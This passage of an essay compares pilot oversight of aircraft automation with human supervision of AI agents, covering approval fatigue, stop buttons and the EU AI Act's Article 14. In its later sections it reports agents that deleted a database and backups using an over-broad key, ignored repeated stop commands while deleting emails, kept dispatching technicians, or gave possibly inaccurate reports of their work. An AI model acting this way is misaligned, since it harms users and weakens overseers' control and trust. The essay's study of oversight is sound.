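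EASA has become more cautious about leaving a pilot alone even briefly. In *Minimum Cockpit Occupancy* (2026), issued in May, it again recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit throughout a flight, advice it had relaxed in 2016. The second person can be a cabin crew member, who opens the door and raises the alarm but does not fly. The recommendation is not binding, and airlines can use other measures if they show these are equally safe.

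EASA cited four events that occurred while one pilot was alone. In the most recent, on a Lufthansa flight in 2024, the first officer lost consciousness while the captain was out of the cockpit. The autopilot flew the aircraft for about 10 minutes until the captain took over. Automation prevented an accident only because nothing else went wrong.

Fatigue makes it harder to rely on one pilot. Daleo (2026), in *Survey*, reports that more than three-quarters of about 7,200 pilots surveyed by the European Cockpit Association had experienced microsleeps (lapses into sleep lasting a few seconds). The association represents pilots and opposes reduced crews, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer. Even a much lower figure would be a concern if no other pilot in the cockpit were awake.

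The United States has also tightened its rules for some smaller jets. In September 2026, the FAA withdrew exemptions from the two-pilot requirement that had let specially trained pilots fly certain Cessna Citations alone. Godlewski (2026), in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*, reports widespread failure to comply with the training conditions. The single-pilot flights reportedly had twice the accident rate of two-pilot Citation flights, but poor training could explain some of the difference. In October, the FAA's administrator supported looking for another way to allow single-pilot flights, according to Daleo (2026), in *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*.

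Unions are campaigning against reduced crews on airliners. In a December 2026 press release, *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, the International Transport Workers' Federation calls the manufacturers' plans cost-cutting. Unions have an interest in protecting jobs, and manufacturers have an interest in selling aircraft that need fewer pilots, so the EASA study is better evidence than either side's campaign. It supports keeping two pilots awake for now.

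### When the automatic action is wrong

The main objection to giving automation final authority is that it can act on false information, as MCAS and the flight control computers on Qantas flight 72 did. An automatic recovery can therefore cause the kind of accident it was meant to prevent.

Whether it improves safety overall depends on how often it misfires and how much harm that does. Suppose that a dangerous situation arises once in 100,000 flight hours, and that pilots acting alone fail to recover in 20 percent of cases. An automatic recovery fails in only 2 percent. It prevents 0.18 crashes per 100,000 hours, or 1.8 per million. These figures are invented, but they show how much the effect of a false activation matters:

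| Share of false activations that cause a crash | The system breaks even if it misfires once every |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5,600 hours |
| 1 in 2 | 280,000 hours |

If false activations are usually harmless, the system can misfire 50 times as often before it does more harm than good. A brief, unnecessary pull-up is normally easy to survive when there is clear sky above, but repeated nose-down trim close to the ground is not. Before letting a system act alone, designers should therefore ask what would happen if it took the same action at the worst possible moment.

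Automatic recovery works best when the same action is almost always right, such as pulling up when an aircraft is about to hit the ground. In a car, stopping is usually safe, but the Cruise accident showed that even a minimal risk manoeuvre can injure someone. When the right action depends on the cause of the failure, designers have more reason to limit the automation's authority and leave the decision to a person, if that person has time to make it. If the person doesn't have time and no automatic action is safe enough, the options left are to prevent the failure or avoid the operation.

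An override helps only if the person can recognise a false activation. A pilot who is conscious and can see clear sky ahead may correctly judge that a recovery is unnecessary, but a disoriented pilot may confidently override a correct one. Requiring a deliberate action, such as pressing a particular switch, reduces the chance of cancelling the recovery by accident.

An override also works for a pilot who intends to crash the aircraft. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out and deliberately flew an Airbus A320 into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. An automatic recovery system might have stopped him, but only if he could not switch it off, and a competent crew would then be unable to stop the same system when its data were false.

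## What do people supervising AI agents need in order to step in?

An AI agent is a program that takes a goal from a person, such as repairing a software fault, and chooses and carries out the steps itself. It may read files, run code or use websites for minutes or hours with little supervision. The supervisor usually has more time than a pilot, because the work can often wait while a person checks it. People still miss a lot. In one experiment, about six in seven of 1,053 paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command when asked.

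In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. They think people who supervise agents for long periods lose the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires. Their position paper draws much of its evidence from other kinds of automation, but recent experiments with agents support parts of their argument.

### Was MCAS "incorrigible"?

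AI safety researchers call a system corrigible if it lets the people responsible for it correct it or switch it off. Some writers on AI safety have described MCAS as a small but real failure of corrigibility. It did a job that pilots normally do, acted on a false reading, and trimmed the nose down again after pilots had trimmed it up. A car's cruise control, by contrast, disengages as soon as the driver brakes.

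Even those who make this argument accept that it has limits. Researchers developed the idea of corrigibility for programmers who want to change or shut down an AI system, and MCAS would not have resisted a software update. MCAS was also a simple automatic function, although engineers could have built the same function with a neural network and had the same accidents. Other writers say that MCAS did what its designers intended with the data it had, so the fault lay in the aircraft as a whole, including the sensor. Another objection is that this was a familiar problem of bad interface design.

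Pilots could interrupt MCAS or switch it off, but the Lion Air 610 crew never switched it off because they had not identified the fault.

The argument therefore combines two questions that are better kept separate: whether the system yields to correction, and whether the person knows enough, soon enough, to correct it. A system can yield completely and still crash. In 1994, a captain on Aeroflot flight 593 let his teenage son sit at the controls with the autopilot on. The boy unknowingly took over when he turned the control wheel far enough to disconnect part of the autopilot. The pilots had previously flown Russian aircraft with audible warnings and apparently missed the silent indicator light. The Airbus crashed, killing all 75 people on board.

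### How agents differ from aircraft

| | Airliner | AI agent writing software |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Many failures develop over seconds or minutes | A harmful command can finish in seconds |
| Undoing a mistake | Possible while there is enough height and speed | Usually possible, but some deletions are permanent |
| Pausing | Impossible in flight | Usually safe between steps |
| What the supervisor reads | Mostly familiar instruments and alerts | Long logs and code that differ for every task |
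| Doing the task unaided | Pilots train and pass regular checks | Some users are experts, while others could not do it |

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 695 publicly reported incidents, including some with simple chatbots. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. That is more than twice as long as Boeing assumed pilots would take to respond to unwanted trim. But to prevent the deletion, a supervisor would have had to notice the command and know that an access key issued for managing web domains could also delete the database.

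In 60 of the incidents, people could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it before it took effect. In 54 of those, the agent was doing most of the work on its own. These figures don't measure how often agents fail, because they include only reported failures.

Most actions by AI agents appear to be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8 percent of nearly a million actions by agents built on its Claude models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude itself classified the actions from limited context, so the figure is rough.

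Pausing an agent is less useful once its actions have had effects outside the computer. In another incident described by Wang and colleagues, an Australian telecommunications company's agent kept sending out technicians by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it did not bring back the technicians it had already sent.

Developers could slow agents down so that people can follow them, but *Human-controllable AI* (2025) says that reducing an AI system's speed or scope to suit its supervisors also makes it less useful. A supervisor who has to read everything may save little effort by delegating the work.

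### Approving without reading

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each action by default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these requests. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But users rejected 39 percent of Claude's plans, which suggests that they review plans more carefully than routine commands.

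The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence, because everyone faced a command they should have refused. The testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

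These testers failed because they did not recognise the danger in the command in front of them, much like Bainbridge's operators filling in their logs. They did not run out of time, as a pilot might, because a permission request stays open until someone answers it.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user, but they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that "confirmation fatigue is real" but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's claims about protection from malicious instructions.

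There is little direct evidence about how time pressure affects people supervising AI agents. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) admitted to being "more mindless" when rushing to finish. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) relies on a study of pathologists for its advice on time pressure, but their work is quite different from reviewing software.

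### When people interrupt

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. In Anthropic's February study, newer users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40 percent. Interruptions rose with experience from 5 percent of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages) to about 9 percent.

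Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but these users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. An interruption rate doesn't show whether people stepped in soon enough, or how many errors they missed. Anthropic also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it before they release it.

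In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted agents to supply missing technical information or a correction. Users of web-browsing agents stepped in when the agent got stuck or ignored a requirement such as a price limit, according to *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026). Some took over before the agent could make a mistake they could not undo.

The first sign that an agent is in trouble may look trivial. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) describes a coding agent that looked for a file in the wrong place, although an earlier search had shown where it was. Later, the agent reported that a setup step was missing, even though it had already inspected code containing that step. A supervisor who saw the first mistake would have had to decide whether to take over, check more closely or let the agent continue.

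In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), six of eight participants said they were unsure when to check on an AI agent, even though they could take control of its screen. When something went wrong, participants typically reread the agent's whole history from the beginning.

Suppose an agent takes 40 steps, with a 1 percent chance of a mistake at each, and a person needs 30 seconds to check a step. Checking every step takes 20 minutes. Checking only the final result saves most of that time, but there is a 33 percent chance that at least one step contains a mistake, which the person then has to find.

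A check at the end comes too late if one of the steps was irreversible, so it makes sense to ask for approval just before such steps and let most of the others run. If Anthropic's estimate is about right, that would mean eight requests for every 1,000 actions, few enough that people might read them. But the software has to identify irreversible actions correctly in advance, and the deleted database shows that an access key can allow more than anyone expects.

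Agents can also stop and ask for help. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. This resembles a takeover request in a car, but the agent can wait for an answer. Asking helps only with problems the agent detects, so people still have to find the others.

### Finished work that looks right

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that used websites. Each study had 12 participants, and in at least the first two, all of them came from a large technology company. In the first, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

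Participants found the agent's log long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three shorter displays. These are the results for tasks where the agent's answer was wrong:

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 39% | 7 min 7 s |
| Explanation linked to evidence | 52% | 4 min 54 s |
| List of requirements and assumptions | 65% | 9 min 2 s |

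Each display was paired with different tasks, so the differences in results between displays may partly reflect task difficulty. Still, participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan but carry out a step badly, and that mistake is harder to see in a flowchart than the plan is.

The researchers then built a new display around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. The second study used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer agents should make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones would not necessarily be easier to spot.

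Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that failed a check (a visible failure), and sometimes faulty code that passed (a silent failure). Participants readily identified the visible failures. They often missed the silent ones while feeling confident, because they ran general checks that could not expose the fault or misread the evidence when they had it. The silent failures resemble the faults masked by the autopilots Norman described.

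Supervisors can't always rely on an agent's summary of its own work either. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) notes that users must trust a report that may be inaccurate or inspect the record of actions themselves. In its user study, people who had experienced a type of failure rated it as more noticeable than did people who hadn't experienced it but thought it plausible.

A person can still contribute judgement that the software lacks. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) reports that a human working with a team of agents detected 12 percent of the agents' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26 percent in the third. The other errors did not necessarily go uncorrected, because the agents caught many themselves through code and logs. The human often found problems that called for scientific judgement, such as results that made no physical sense.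 Supervisors may do more good by looking for such errors than by rereading every command.

### Keeping supervisors able to do the work

To spot such errors, supervisors have to know the subject. Friedrichsen's *AI and the ironies of automation* extends Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators to people who supervise agents. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed already felt their coding skills were "getting rusty". That is one person's impression, and the evidence of skill loss in endoscopy is mixed.

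Mitchell and colleagues recommend that supervisors regularly work without AI, much as pilots hand-fly. They also suggest taking breaks, rotating people between tasks, and planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. Planted errors would give supervisors something to find, as unannounced failures in a simulator do for pilots. They warn that employers could misuse such monitoring to judge workers' performance.

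*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example from air traffic control in which experienced controllers repeatedly test an AI system and decide when to use it. This gives part of the supervision to people who are not busy with traffic at the time.

Experienced users do seem to change how they supervise agents, according to Anthropic's data, which gives some support to the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues object that a search engine returns results for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions. Experiments by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that better displays can save time without making people much better at finding errors, so better displays may not solve the problem.

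More reliable agents would reduce the need to step in. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Needing fewer interventions is a gain, but it leaves supervisors with less practice for the failures that remain.

### What the law and companies require

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include some used in hiring and critical infrastructure. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, watch for anomalies and interpret its output. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and to disregard, override or reverse what it produces. They also need a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the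 system "to a halt in a safe state".

An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system. An ordinary coding assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

Article 14 covers much of what pilots have needed in practice, but it doesn't specify how quickly an overseer must respond or how many errors they must catch. Aircraft manufacturers assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, which was often unrealistic, but investigators could at least compare that figure with what pilots did. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how to check that a system complies. A useful test would present trained supervisors with realistic failures and count how many they stop in time.

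In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that requires its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. In October its chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but it plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027.

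Anthropic opposes rules that would make people approve every action, and would rather regulators asked whether people can monitor an agent and intervene effectively. If the automatic check in its Claude Code agent blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user may have been doing something else for an hour and, like a pilot when the autopilot disconnects, has to take over just when there is a problem. But the agent waits for the user's decision, so the user has time to find out what happened.

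### Is a stop button enough?

Supervisors need a stop button that works from wherever they are. Wang and colleagues describe a user who watched an agent keep deleting emails from her inbox despite her repeated commands to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone, and by the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had deleted more than 200 emails. Typed commands go through the same channel as the agent's other instructions, so a dependable stop control should cut off the agent's access directly.

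The supervisor also has to know when to press the button. A person who sees only a reassuring summary from an agent may understand the problem no better than the Lion Air 610 crew understood theirs, and a better button would not correct that lack of understanding.

Even a prompt and successful stop can leave the system in a bad state, as the Ethiopian crew found when they cut power to the trim. If someone stops an agent halfway through moving customer records between two databases, some records may be in both and others in neither. The supervisor would then need to know what the agent had already changed and be able to repair the records.

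Making an agent stop "in a safe state", as Article 14 requires, is therefore harder than providing a stop button. For many software tasks, engineers can do this by grouping changes so that either all of them take effect or none do, and by keeping backups where the agent cannot delete them. Actions such as sending an email or dispatching a technician can only be stopped safely before they happen.
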